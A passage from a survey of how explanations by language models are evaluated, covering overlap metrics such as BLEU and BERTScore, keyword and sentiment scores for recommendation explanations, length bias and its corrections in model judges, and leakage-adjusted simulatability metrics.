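| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| CIDEr | 0.245 | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
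| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| BLEU (up to four words) | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

BERTScore had the highest correlation overall, at 0.293. On VCR, the correlations for BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr were not statistically significant. The threshold was strict (p < 0.001), and with nearly 1,200 explanations, CIDEr's correlation of 0.093 would probably have been significant at the more usual 0.05 level, but it would still be far too low to be useful.

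The researchers suggest that the metrics did worst on VCR because its explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing. This fits the premise about resemblance, which should hold best where there is one obvious reason. Noise in the human ratings also lowers the correlations, but it would explain the gap between VQA-X and VCR only if the raters were much less consistent on VCR's film scenes.

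The results are now historical, since all four models are far weaker than current ones. Other work from the same year was only slightly more encouraging. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) used BLEURT for evaluation because Clinciu and colleagues had found that it matched human ratings better than BLEU did, although the best metric in their study reached a correlation of only 0.39.

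### Grammar, sufficiency and conciseness

Comparing automatic metrics with human ratings of separate qualities gives some idea of what the metrics measure. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a system that rewrites a language model's explanation to remove irrelevant material and keep what supports the answer. Three crowdworkers rated explanations from 1 to 3 on grammar, factuality, new information, sufficiency and conciseness. The researchers compared these ratings with BLEU and BERTScore on a set of commonsense questions.

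BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with human ratings of grammar, but clearly disagreed with ratings of sufficiency and conciseness. Many explanations with low BLEU scores had good human ratings. BERTScore had the same problem to a lesser degree.

A system's average BLEU score can fall even when its average quality ratings rise. Rewriting raised the average conciseness rating from 1.73 to 2.59 and sufficiency from 2.02 to 2.17, with small gains on the other three qualities. BLEU for single words fell from 14.31 to 13.12, while BERTScore rose from 84.38 to 85.02.

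Even the link with grammar may be weaker than it looks. Another method, which extracted pieces of the original explanation, was rated only 1.95 for grammar, against 2.88 for the unedited explanations, yet its single-word BLEU was slightly higher, at 14.47 against 14.31. Most other methods had grammar ratings close to the maximum of 3, so there was little variation for a metric to track.

### Correlations with newer models

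More recent studies report anything from very poor agreement to correlations of 0.7. The highest values come from tasks that leave little freedom about what to write, or in which raters compared the text with a reference.

*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) generated repair actions for car warranty claims. Human raters scored how well each proposed repair matched the one on record. The Spearman correlation with their ratings was 0.579 for BLEU, 0.676 for BERTScore, 0.703 for BLEURT and 0.724 for a model judge. These results support the premise that metrics capture resemblance, at least for short technical texts. They do not show whether the recorded repair was right or whether a different repair would have worked.

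*BenGER* (2026) is closer to explanation, because it tests written legal reasoning about German cases. Human graders marked 45 solutions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On the 15 solutions written by language models, the Pearson correlation with the grades was 0.70 for BLEU, 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.59 for BERTScore. A legal solution has to name particular provisions and apply them in set terms, so good solutions may share much of their wording. With only 15 texts, however, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9.

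*BALSAM* (2025) covered more varied tasks and collected 16,764 human judgements of answers by 22 language models to questions in Arabic. BLEU and ROUGE again correlated very poorly with the human judgements. Arabic words change form a great deal, which makes exact matching harder, but BERTScore was only somewhat better, and its correlation varied widely between categories. None of these three studies rated explanations of a system's own answers, so there is still little evidence on such explanations from current models.

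### Why adding metrics helps little

Researchers often report several metrics in the hope that one makes up for another's weaknesses. In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) tested this on nine datasets of dialogue, image descriptions, summaries and translations, with over 270,000 scores. For each pair of measures, they calculated the share of system pairs that the two measures ranked in opposite order. A share of 0 means the rankings are identical, and two unrelated rankings would average 0.5.

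| Comparison | Share of pairs in opposite order | Equivalent Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Two human criteria | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Two automatic metrics | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A human criterion and an automatic metric | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The metrics, including newer ones based on language models, agreed with each other much more than with people. Colombo and colleagues also trained a program to predict human ratings from all the metrics. On data it had not seen, its predictions rarely had a correlation above 0.4 with the human ratings. A program that used human ratings on the other criteria did much better, and adding the automatic metrics did not improve it further.

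In the truck example, every word-matching metric in the table ranks the negated copy far above the paraphrase, so their average does too. Averaging does not remove this error, because all these metrics reward closeness to the same sentence and so share it. A halo effect could inflate the agreement between human criteria, but the metrics would still be inadequate, because they predict even the raters' overall impression poorly.

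Colombo and colleagues propose that new metrics should agree with human judgements and also differ from existing metrics. For explanations, checking whether the text contradicts the answer would add more than another measure of overlap with the reference.

### What researchers do in practice

These weaknesses have had little effect on which metrics people use. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 110 papers from two 2023 conferences, of which 102 evaluated a system. They counted 634 uses of automatic metrics under 283 names, with BLEU and ROUGE the most common. The papers gave no reason for choosing the metric in 76.9% of these uses, and in another 10.3% the only reason was that earlier work had used it. They justified only five uses by arguing that the metric correlates with human judgement.

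It is also not always clear what a score refers to. "BLEU" covers several variants that split and count words differently, so their scores are not comparable. Nearly two thirds of the papers that used BLEU gave no details of the implementation.

Yang and colleagues, whose survey extends to 2025, call the persistence of BLEU and ROUGE "metric inertia". Newer metrics usually appear alongside the old ones instead of replacing them. The old metrics persist partly because many datasets come with a single reference per item, which makes overlap quick to compute, and presumably also because a paper needs the same metric as its predecessors to compare results.

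Work on explanations follows the same practice. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) scored explanations with BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and two other automatic methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still uses BLEU and BERTScore on *e-SNLI*, and treats similarity to human explanations as a sign of how plausible users would find the text. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) does the same with BARTScore, which measures how likely a language model is to produce one text from the other. The raters in *e-ViL* judged roughly this kind of plausibility, and the best metric had a correlation of 0.293 with their judgements. Some developers go further and use overlap scores as training rewards.

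### What the metrics are still good for

Overlap metrics take little compute, give the same result every time, and can detect some very bad texts. "The first sentence entails the second" shares no word with the truck reference and scores 0 on all the word-matching metrics. An empty text or one about the wrong topic would also score at or near 0. But the paraphrase gets a BLEU of 0 too, so a low score is a reason to read an explanation but isn't enough to reject it. A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is good either, as the negated copy shows.

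A better defence is that the metrics may rank whole systems more accurately than single texts. Whether one explanation happens to share the reference's wording is partly luck, and over thousands of explanations much of that luck evens out. The three main models of Camburu and colleagues fit this view:

| Model | BLEU | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a label, then explains it | 22.40 | 34.68% |
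| Explains first | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Explains first, with attention to individual words of the input | 27.58 | 64.27% |

BLEU ranks the models correctly, but a gain of 5 points understates the improvement, since the share of correct explanations almost doubled. All three models learned from the same references and have similar designs, so differences in style are unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

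The results of *e-ViL* are more mixed. The paper combined BERTScore with several overlap metrics to choose settings for its models, because human evaluation of every setting would have cost too much. This combined score picked the model that people preferred on VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE, though on VQA-X it ranked the other three models in the reverse of the human order. On VCR it put FME first, with 34.8 against 27.6 for the runner-up, e-UG, but people preferred e-UG by 65.1 to 58.5.

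Comparisons between systems with different styles are riskier. In the study by Li and colleagues, a model trained on the dataset's own explanations had a single-word BLEU of 27.79, more than twice the rewriting system's 13.12. People found the trained model's explanations somewhat more sufficient, but much less concise and less informative. The trained model had learned how the annotators phrase things, which raised its BLEU score. BLEU is therefore a reasonable first check on successive versions of one system trained on the same references, but a poor way to compare that system with a language model that has never seen them.

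## Keyword counts and length

Researchers who study explanations of recommendations often check whether the text mentions the right keyword, a feature of the recommended item such as a hotel's breakfast or location. This test is narrower than measuring similarity to a whole reference explanation. The keywords usually come from customer reviews. A program picks out a review sentence that mentions a feature, and researchers treat that sentence as the reference explanation of why that customer would like the item.

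### Four keyword scores

Li, Zhang and Chen (2022), in *Personalized Prompt Learning for Explainable Recommendation*, used four such scores for hotels, films and restaurants. For N generated explanations, they are:

feature matching ratio = (explanations that contain the required feature) / N

feature coverage ratio = (different features in all N explanations together) / (different features in the dataset)

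feature diversity = average number of features that two explanations share, over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs

unique sentence ratio = (different explanations) / N

Higher values are better, except for feature diversity, which despite its name counts the features that explanations share. The required feature is the one in the reference sentence. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) describes a version in which the system receives the feature as input, so the matching ratio measures whether the system followed the instruction to mention it.

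Suppose a booking site gives four travellers a reason to choose a hotel, and the required feature is "breakfast" each time. The dataset contains five features: breakfast, location, pool, staff and view.

| Traveller | Explanation | Features found | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Breakfast was awful." | breakfast | Yes |
| 2 | "Breakfast, location, pool." | breakfast, location, pool | Yes |
| 3 | "You can fill up on eggs, fruit and fresh bread before you go out." | none | No |
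| 4 | "Breakfast was awful." | breakfast | Yes |

The feature matching ratio is 3/4, the coverage ratio 3/5 and the unique sentence ratio 3/4. Each of the three pairs among explanations 1, 2 and 4 shares one feature, and the other three pairs share none, so feature diversity is 3/6, or 0.5.

The third traveller's explanation is the only one that gives a proper reason to book, but it is also the only one that fails. Replacing it with the single word "Breakfast" would raise the matching ratio to 1. Feature diversity would worsen from 0.5 to 1, because the current explanation contains no recognised feature and so shares none with the others.

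Chen and colleagues also describe precision and recall for features. Precision is the share of the explanation's features that the customer's review also mentions, and recall is the share of the review's features that the explanation mentions. If the review mentions only breakfast, the bare list has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/3. Precision therefore penalises the list, but "Breakfast was awful" still scores 1 on both measures.

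Keyword scores do catch repetition, which BLEU misses. On hotel data, one of the older systems that Li, Zhang and Chen tested wrote nearly the same few sentences for everyone. Its unique sentence ratio rounded to 0.00, yet its single-word BLEU was 13.76, not far below the best system's 16.02. Another system did well on three of the four scores, with a unique sentence ratio of 0.94 and the best coverage and feature diversity. But its BLEU was only 3.45, and the researchers warn that its text might be of little use to readers.

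The matching ratio hardly separated the eight systems, which all scored between 0.05 and 0.07 on the hotel data. At least 93 of every 100 explanations therefore missed the required feature. An explanation that missed it could still be good, because the dataset has over 5,000 features and a traveller whose review mentioned breakfast might have been just as glad to read about the location.

Li, Zhang and Chen did not ask people to rate the new explanations. They argued that better scores should mean more useful explanations, because earlier research had linked users' opinions to relevance, repetition and the presence of features. That link may hold on average, but it gives little protection against texts like those in the table.

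### Likes and dislikes

The complaint about breakfast passes because keyword matching ignores whether the text praises or criticises the feature. Shimizu, Wada and colleagues found the same problem in the reference explanations themselves (*Disentangling Likes and Dislikes in Personalized Generative Explainable Recommendation*, 2024). A widely used dataset reduced one film review to "gets off to a great start", dropping its complaints about predictability and too many deaths. Another film got a rave review, but the dataset kept a remark about readers with a bad sense of humour and recorded the reviewer's opinion of the humour as "bad".

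The researchers built new datasets from reviews of films, restaurants and beers. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, summarised each review in at most 15 words and then listed the customer's likes and dislikes separately. Human annotators checked 100 records from each dataset and accepted at least 95% on every criterion.

Shimizu and colleagues then proposed two kinds of score. For the sentiment score, GPT-4o-mini extracts the likes and dislikes from the generated explanation, and a program classifies the text as only positive, only negative or mixed. The score is the share of explanations in the same class as their reference. The content scores use BERTScore to compare the likes in the explanation with those in the reference, and separately the dislikes. The score for dislikes is 1 if neither text has any and 0 if only one does.

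To see what the new scores add, they modified two existing systems, PETER and PEPLER, so that each received a prediction of the customer's star rating before writing. Here are the results for films:

| System | Sentiment score | BERTScore | Feature matching (likes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETER | 0.545 | 0.888 | 0.181 |
| PETER with predicted rating | 0.570 | 0.890 | 0.183 |
| PEPLER | 0.569 | 0.888 | 0.170 |
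| PEPLER with predicted rating | 0.600 | 0.889 | 0.173 |
| PEPLER with true rating | 0.650 | 0.890 | 0.169 |

The explanations matched the customers' sentiments more often, but the older scores barely changed. With the true rating, PEPLER's sentiment score rose another five points while its feature matching fell slightly. The original PETER scores higher than the original PEPLER on feature matching but lower on sentiment, so which system looks better also depends on the score used.

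The sentiment score is still coarse. In an example from Shimizu and colleagues, a customer loved a film's storyline but disliked its visuals, and the generated explanation says the reverse. Both texts express mixed sentiment, so the explanation scores well on sentiment. The content scores should catch the swap, but they depend on BERTScore, which tends to give high values even to loosely related texts. The annotators checked the data rather than the new scores, so it is unclear how closely the scores match readers' judgements.

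### Three ways to gain from length

Keyword scores also tend to reward long explanations, which have more room for keywords. Length can raise a score in three ways, which need different remedies. The extra text may be useful, raters may prefer long texts regardless of content, or each added statement may simply give another chance to earn a point.

Listing more features raises recall even when the features are chosen at random. Suppose a hotel has ten features and a traveller cares about two of them. A program that picks features at random has an average recall (the share of relevant features it names) of 0.2 if it lists two features and 0.8 if it lists eight, although it knows nothing about the traveller. Its average precision is 0.2 in both cases. Length has the same effect on feature coverage, ROUGE, and rubrics that count how many criteria a text meets, because an extra sentence may meet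 another criterion and rarely undoes one already met. A system that outputs every fact it has gets perfect recall, and training on rubrics can produce long answers for the same reason. Measuring precision or setting a word limit largely solves this problem.

It is harder to tell whether a judge prefers useful content or just length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a model judge compares each answer with a baseline answer. Both the judge and the baseline were versions of GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 for detailed answers, its win rate (the share of comparisons it won) against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 65.8%. When they asked for concise answers, it fell to 16.0%. But when they repeated each ordinary answer three times, the longer text lost more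 often than it won, as did answers padded with broad, unrelated details.

They conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. The experiment shows that this judge did not simply count words. However, a text repeated three times is obviously defective, and the judge's penalty for repetition could hide a milder preference for length.

### A study of film recommendations

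In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (September 2026), Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues measured how ratings of explanations for film recommendations vary with the explanations' length. The study's recommender searches a network of users, films, genres and people for a path from a user to a new film. One path leads from a user who watched *Interstellar*, through the genre "drama", to *Dark Water*.

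A language model wrote explanations for 989 recommendations, using 18 prompts. The prompts varied in whether they described the user's expertise, listed films the user had watched, described the recommender and the path it had found, or named transparency as the goal. Every prompt set a limit of one paragraph. The average length per prompt ranged from 28 words, for the prompt that gave only the path, to 150 words.

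Fourteen language models rated all the explanations, producing almost nine million ratings. The human study used 100 explanations from five of the prompts. Each of the 216 participants saw eight explanations, all from the same prompt, so about 17 people rated each one. People and models rated their agreement with the same six statements from 1 to 5. The statements covered satisfaction, transparency, understanding why the film appeared, ability to spot wrong recommendations, persuasiveness, and the quality of the recommendation.

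| What the prompt contained | Average from people | Average from models |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, goal of transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay reader, goal of transparency, films watched | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Lay reader, films watched | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| Films watched | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| Path only | 3.12 | 2.61 |

Word count had a Spearman correlation of 0.458 with the human ratings and 0.506 with the models' ratings. Both groups also gave higher ratings to texts that were harder to read. The correlation with a standard measure of reading ease was −0.307 for people and −0.533 for models.

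Much of the correlation with length could come from the path-only prompt, which produced the shortest texts and the lowest ratings. If its 20 explanations were both the 20 shortest and the 20 lowest rated, and length made no difference to ratings among the other 80, the correlation across all 100 would still be about 0.48. The real ratings surely overlapped between prompts, so 0.48 is an upper limit on this effect. Correlations within each prompt would show whether people also preferred the longer of two explanations of the same kind.

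The longer explanations contained more information, but some of it was false. The highest-rated prompt included nothing about the user's tastes or the recommender's path, and without such information the language model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. Of the five prompts, only the lowest-rated one included the actual path. Participants judged recommendations meant for somebody else, so they had little chance of noticing what was made up. A customer would be more likely to notice if an explanation claimed they loved a film they had never seen.

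Individual human ratings were very noisy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.04 to 0.11 among people who saw the same kind of explanation. Averages over 17 such ratings have an estimated reliability of about 0.4 to 0.7, so noise probably weakened the correlation with length. The models also agreed poorly on exact ratings (alpha was at most 0.30 for any prompt and statement), but they ranked the explanations fairly similarly (the average Kendall's τ was 0.66). The model closest to the human ratings had a τ of 0.41 with them. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend using larger models as judges and checking facts separately, since neither people nor models reliably noticed false content.

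### Longer explanations and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) varied the length of explanations while keeping the question and answer the same. Participants saw a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

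In the main experiment, 179 people judged 40 questions each. The explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence and came in three lengths. Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The third version contained only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", with no reason, and had a median of nine words. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in every version, so differences between questions could not explain the results.

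People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there isn't, was 25 for long versus short explanations and over 100 for short explanations versus none.

The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that people were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reason given. The Bayes factor was 0.23, meaning the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference than if there was one. The models' own probabilities, which participants never saw, scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the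 same measure.

This is good evidence that length can raise confidence without improving judgement, at least among people who know little about the subject. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right less often than the model. An expert might have found a mistake in a longer argument that a short one would have hidden. The longer versions also gave more reasons, so people may have responded to those rather than to the length, even though the reasons did not help them. To separate the two, researchers would have to pad an explanation without adding reasons.

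### Correcting for length

One remedy is to compare texts of similar length. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write baseline answers in five length bands, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each answer under evaluation with a baseline from the same band. Explanations would need much narrower bands, since average lengths in the film study ranged from 28 to 150 words, all within the first band. A prescribed length can also distort the baseline, because the writer may pad to reach 500 words or leave out something important to stay under 200.

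Another remedy is regression, which estimates how much length affects the verdict and then predicts the verdict for texts of equal length. Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, used it to evaluate explanations that combine the reasoning of several language models. A model judge chose between the best-supported explanation of an answer and another explanation of the same answer. The regression had this form:

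log-odds of choosing the best-supported explanation = constant + 1.19 × log₂(length ratio) + effect of order + effect of the question

Each doubling of the relative length therefore multiplied the odds by about 3.3. An otherwise undecided judge would have chosen a text twice as long about 77% of the time. The judge chose the best-supported explanation in 57% of the actual comparisons, and correcting for length raised this to 61%, the rate the regression predicted for texts of equal length.

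The best-known correction is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced for comparisons with a baseline. They fit this model to the judge's verdicts:

P(answer wins) = logistic(model effect + length effect + instruction effect)

length effect = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and turns 0 into 50%. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. After estimating φ, the researchers set the length effect to zero and average the predicted probabilities to get the length-controlled win rate. Suppose the other effects add up to zero, φ is 1, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline. The length effect is 0.76 and the predicted win rate is 68%, but the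 length-controlled win rate is 50%.

Controlling for length made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to be verbose rather than concise raised its ordinary win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

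The correction also created a new way to inflate scores. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the bad results to the answers' short length, so the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, compared with an ordinary win rate of 3.7%. A safeguard in the final version reduced the length-controlled rate only to 12.2%.

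### Losing content along with length

A regression on length can also remove real quality differences when longer texts are better because of what they add. Suppose one system always gives only one of the two steps in the truck inference, in 8 words, and another always gives both, in 16. Readers prefer the second system because it is complete, but completeness and length always occur together here, so the regression cannot separate their effects. If it attributes the whole advantage to length, the two systems get equal adjusted scores.

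*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that length-controlled win rates require every system to produce both long and short texts. AlpacaEval does not check this, according to the paper, so its length-controlled win rates may be wrong for some systems.

Hu and colleagues tested how much content the correction removes. They gave GPT-4 three different instructions and had both people and a model judge compare the results with GPT-4's ordinary answers, and then with baseline answers of similar length. These are the win rates in percent:

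| Instruction | People | Judge | Judge, length-controlled | People, similar length | Judge, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

People clearly preferred the answers that were detailed, relevant and logical, but the length-controlled win rate put them level with the ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues treat the 17-point gap as an error in the length correction. That is somewhat unfair, because the correction is meant to predict preferences at equal length. People who saw answers of similar length still preferred the improved ones in 58.9% of cases, so the correction removed about 9 points that came from quality rather than length. For the concise answers it erred the other way, by about 6 points, and for the merely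 detailed ones by only 2.

Even a comparison at similar length can hide useful content. A longer baseline usually contains more, so a fuller answer loses part of its advantage. This is appropriate for judging which system uses its words better, but not for deciding which explanation a reader should get. Researchers should therefore report the ordinary score, the length-corrected score and the average length together. If the two scores differ greatly, someone has to read the longer texts to see what the extra words contain.

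### When shorter is better

So far the aim has been to stop length from distorting the score, but sometimes the reader needs a short explanation. Hu and colleagues describe a request to judge whether a tweet is offensive. The model judge preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one because the question was simple.

Brevity also saves time. Parulekar and colleagues had 18 students study how several language models had reached their answers. The students saw a compact graph of the main steps, a transcript of a debate between the models, or twelve separate lines of reasoning with a count of the votes. They identified the central argument and the point of disagreement about equally well in all three formats, scoring 82% with the graph and the separate lines and 79% with the debate. But the graph took a median of 3.4 minutes per question, against 4.4 for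 the debate and 5.1 for the separate lines, and 14 of the 18 students preferred it for future use. The graph was also better organised, so its brevity may not fully explain these advantages.

A short text also has less room for errors. Shimizu and colleagues limited their summaries to 15 words partly to keep the language model from inventing things, and the film study shows that a model can do so when it has a whole paragraph to fill and few facts. Such errors matter most when readers cannot check the claims themselves.

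If the intended use limits the length of an explanation, for example to one line per hotel on a phone screen, developers can apply that limit to every system before the evaluation. Raters can then judge which explanation uses the space best.

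## Whether an explanation helps its reader predict or check the answer

Similarity, keywords and length describe the text of an explanation. Researchers can also test whether the explanation helps readers, usually by asking them to predict what the system will answer or to decide whether an answer is right. A developer looking for faults in a system needs to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who has asked a chatbot about a medicine needs to know whether to believe the reply.

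### Predicting the system's answer

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the system's output. The observer can be a person or another model, and predicts each output with and without the explanation:

simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose an observer predicts the labels a system gave to ten sentence pairs. The observer gets 6 right from the sentences alone and 8 right with the explanations, so simulatability is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

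Observers try to predict the system's label, even if that label is wrong. Suppose the system called the truck pair neutral and explained that a man can lean over a truck without touching it. Most observers would expect entailment from the sentences alone, then switch to neutral after reading the explanation. The explanation would therefore raise simulatability, even though the dataset's label is entailment.

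But a system could also leak the label by writing "The answer is entailment" or "The answer is neutral" under each pair. This label leakage explains nothing, yet the observer would get all ten right. Simulatability would then be 0.4, the highest value possible for someone who got six right without explanations.

### Three corrections for leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, add a third prediction, for which the observer sees only the explanation. If that prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers calculate the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and then average the two results:

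LAS = (average gain among leaking explanations + average gain among non-leaking explanations) / 2

Suppose that eight of the ten explanations leak.

| Explanations | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 leaking | 5 | 8 | 0.375 |
| 2 non-leaking | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

LAS is (0.375 − 0.5) / 2, or about −0.06, although plain simulatability is 0.2. Weighting the two groups equally keeps the many leaking explanations from hiding that the others misled the observer, but it also means that two explanations determine half the score. This is a practical problem because Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human explanations in *e-SNLI* leak. If all of them leak, one group is empty and LAS is undefined.

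LAS also doesn't remove the benefit of a leak, because an observer who reads the label off the explanation still adds to the gain within the leaking group. The leakage test can flag good reasons as well as restatements of the label, since both can give the label away. Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a defect in itself.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, instead measure what an explanation adds to a restatement of the label. For a premise about a dog in the surf and a hypothesis about a dog at the beach, the restatement is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." The score is:

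REV = log p(answer | restatement, explanation) − log p(answer | restatement)

Suppose the observer model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.8 after reading the restatement for the truck pair. An explanation that only restates the label leaves the probability at 0.8 and scores 0, while a reason that raises it to 0.9 scores 0.17 bits. But if the probability were already 0.99 after the restatement, even a reason that raised it to 1 would score only about 0.01 bits.

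*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) trains the observer model to ignore leaks. A small model first learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. It is too simple to follow an argument, so the words it relies on most are probably leaks. A second model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, so that different versions of the explanation leak different answers. The observer trains on all the versions with the true answer as its target. A penalty favours predictions that work equally well across the versions, so the observer learns to disregard the words that changed. The RORA score is the gain in the log probability of the answer when this observer has the explanation, compared with a model that has only the question.

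Jiang and colleagues tested the metrics on yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. In the table, RQ is plain simulatability with the correct answer as the target. The columns use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts written by people | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
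| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Question and answer as one statement | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

Only RORA scores both sets of facts above both empty texts. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer. The observer model probably could not predict the label with certainty from the restatement, and an explicit "True" or "False" removed that uncertainty. REV therefore works best when the restatement reveals the label clearly, but a reason can then add little to the score.

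RORA's advantage is less clear for ordinary explanations, because RORA and RQ both ranked the explanations of four language models in the same order as human raters did. RORA also depends on the small model to find the leaks, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that leaks are often hard to separate from reasons. For example, in "leaning over the truck implies touching it", the word "implies" gives away the label but also connects the two steps of the argument.

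None of these metrics measures whether an explanation is true. Chen and colleagues point out that REV can be positive for an explanation of a wrong answer, as long as the explanation supports that answer with new information.

### People in the observer's place

Hase and colleagues also compared their metric, LAS, with human judgement. They trained four systems based on T5, a language model from 2019, on *e-SNLI* and on the commonsense questions of CoS-E, and used another T5 model as the observer. BLEU showed no correlation with LAS. On *e-SNLI*, the four systems had nearly equal BLEU scores, from 19.4 to 20.9, but their LAS ranged from −15.8 to 6.7 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for human explanations.

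Three of the researchers then took the observer's place for 600 examples. Each example needed three predictions, from the input, the explanation and both, and a different researcher made each one. The Spearman correlation between the researchers' results and the model's was 0.53 for whether an explanation leaked and 0.29 for the LAS values of single examples. The metric therefore tracked expert simulation, but only moderately for single explanations. In most disagreements about leakage, the model had missed a leak. The researchers could predict the output from 87 of the 214 explanations that the model classified as non-leaking. These missed leaks matter because the non-leaking group determines half of LAS.

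For the second comparison, crowdworkers rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which came from people and which from the systems. After a quality check, 902 ratings remained. LAS predicted these ratings poorly. The strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer. On e-SNLI, explanations that revealed the answer averaged 3.21 and the others 3.02. On CoS-E, the averages were 2.58 and 2.44.

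These differences are small, and they don't prove that the workers valued restatements. The workers may have been rewarding clarity, since a clear reason often reveals the answer too. Either way, an explanation can get higher human ratings when it reveals the answer, which LAS, REV and RORA are designed to discount.

### Training for usefulness

Hase and colleagues finally tried to train systems to write more useful explanations. A system and an observer model learned together, and the system's explanations earned this reward:

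reward = α × p(output | input, explanation) − (1 − α) × p(output | explanation)

The first term pays for explanations that help the observer, and the second penalises leakage. The weight α sets the balance. The researchers tried two training methods, one of which was unstable. With the other, LAS changed as follows:

| System | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains from the input alone | *e-SNLI* | −15.83 | −10.08 |
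| Explains from the input and its label | *e-SNLI* | 4.34 | 3.03 |
| Explains from the input alone | CoS-E | −7.07 | −6.32 |
| Explains from the input and its label | CoS-E | −1.31 | 3.08 |

LAS rose in three of the four cases, but only the first change was statistically significant. In that case LAS stayed negative, so the explanations still made the observer's predictions worse.

The result shows that training can raise this metric in at least one setting. It remains unclear whether the explanations also became more useful to people, because the human comparisons covered only explanations from before this training. The system was trained with an observer model that did the same task as the one in the metric, so it may have learned wording that suits such models. Hase and colleagues suspect that this kind of training widens the gap between human and model observers.

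In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested their trained system with people. Five crowdworkers answered each question, read a generated explanation and answered again. The researchers called an explanation useful if the majority answer changed from wrong to right, and not useful if the final majority answer was wrong. If the majority was right both times, the researchers could not tell whether the explanation was useful. For yes/no questions, 18% of the explanations from GPT-3 and two smaller models were useful, 35% were not, and 47% were uncertain. The low share of useful explanations therefore partly reflects how many questions people could already answer.

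The training reward measured whether an explanation helped another model answer related questions. Its association with human usefulness was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is weak but much stronger than the 0.04 for BERTScore. After training, the share of one small model's explanations that were useful rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. This is more direct evidence than a rise in LAS, though the gain is small.

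A useful explanation can still be false. For example, one explanation that counted as useful dated the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, but it still led people to the correct answer that Al Capone could have read its works.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

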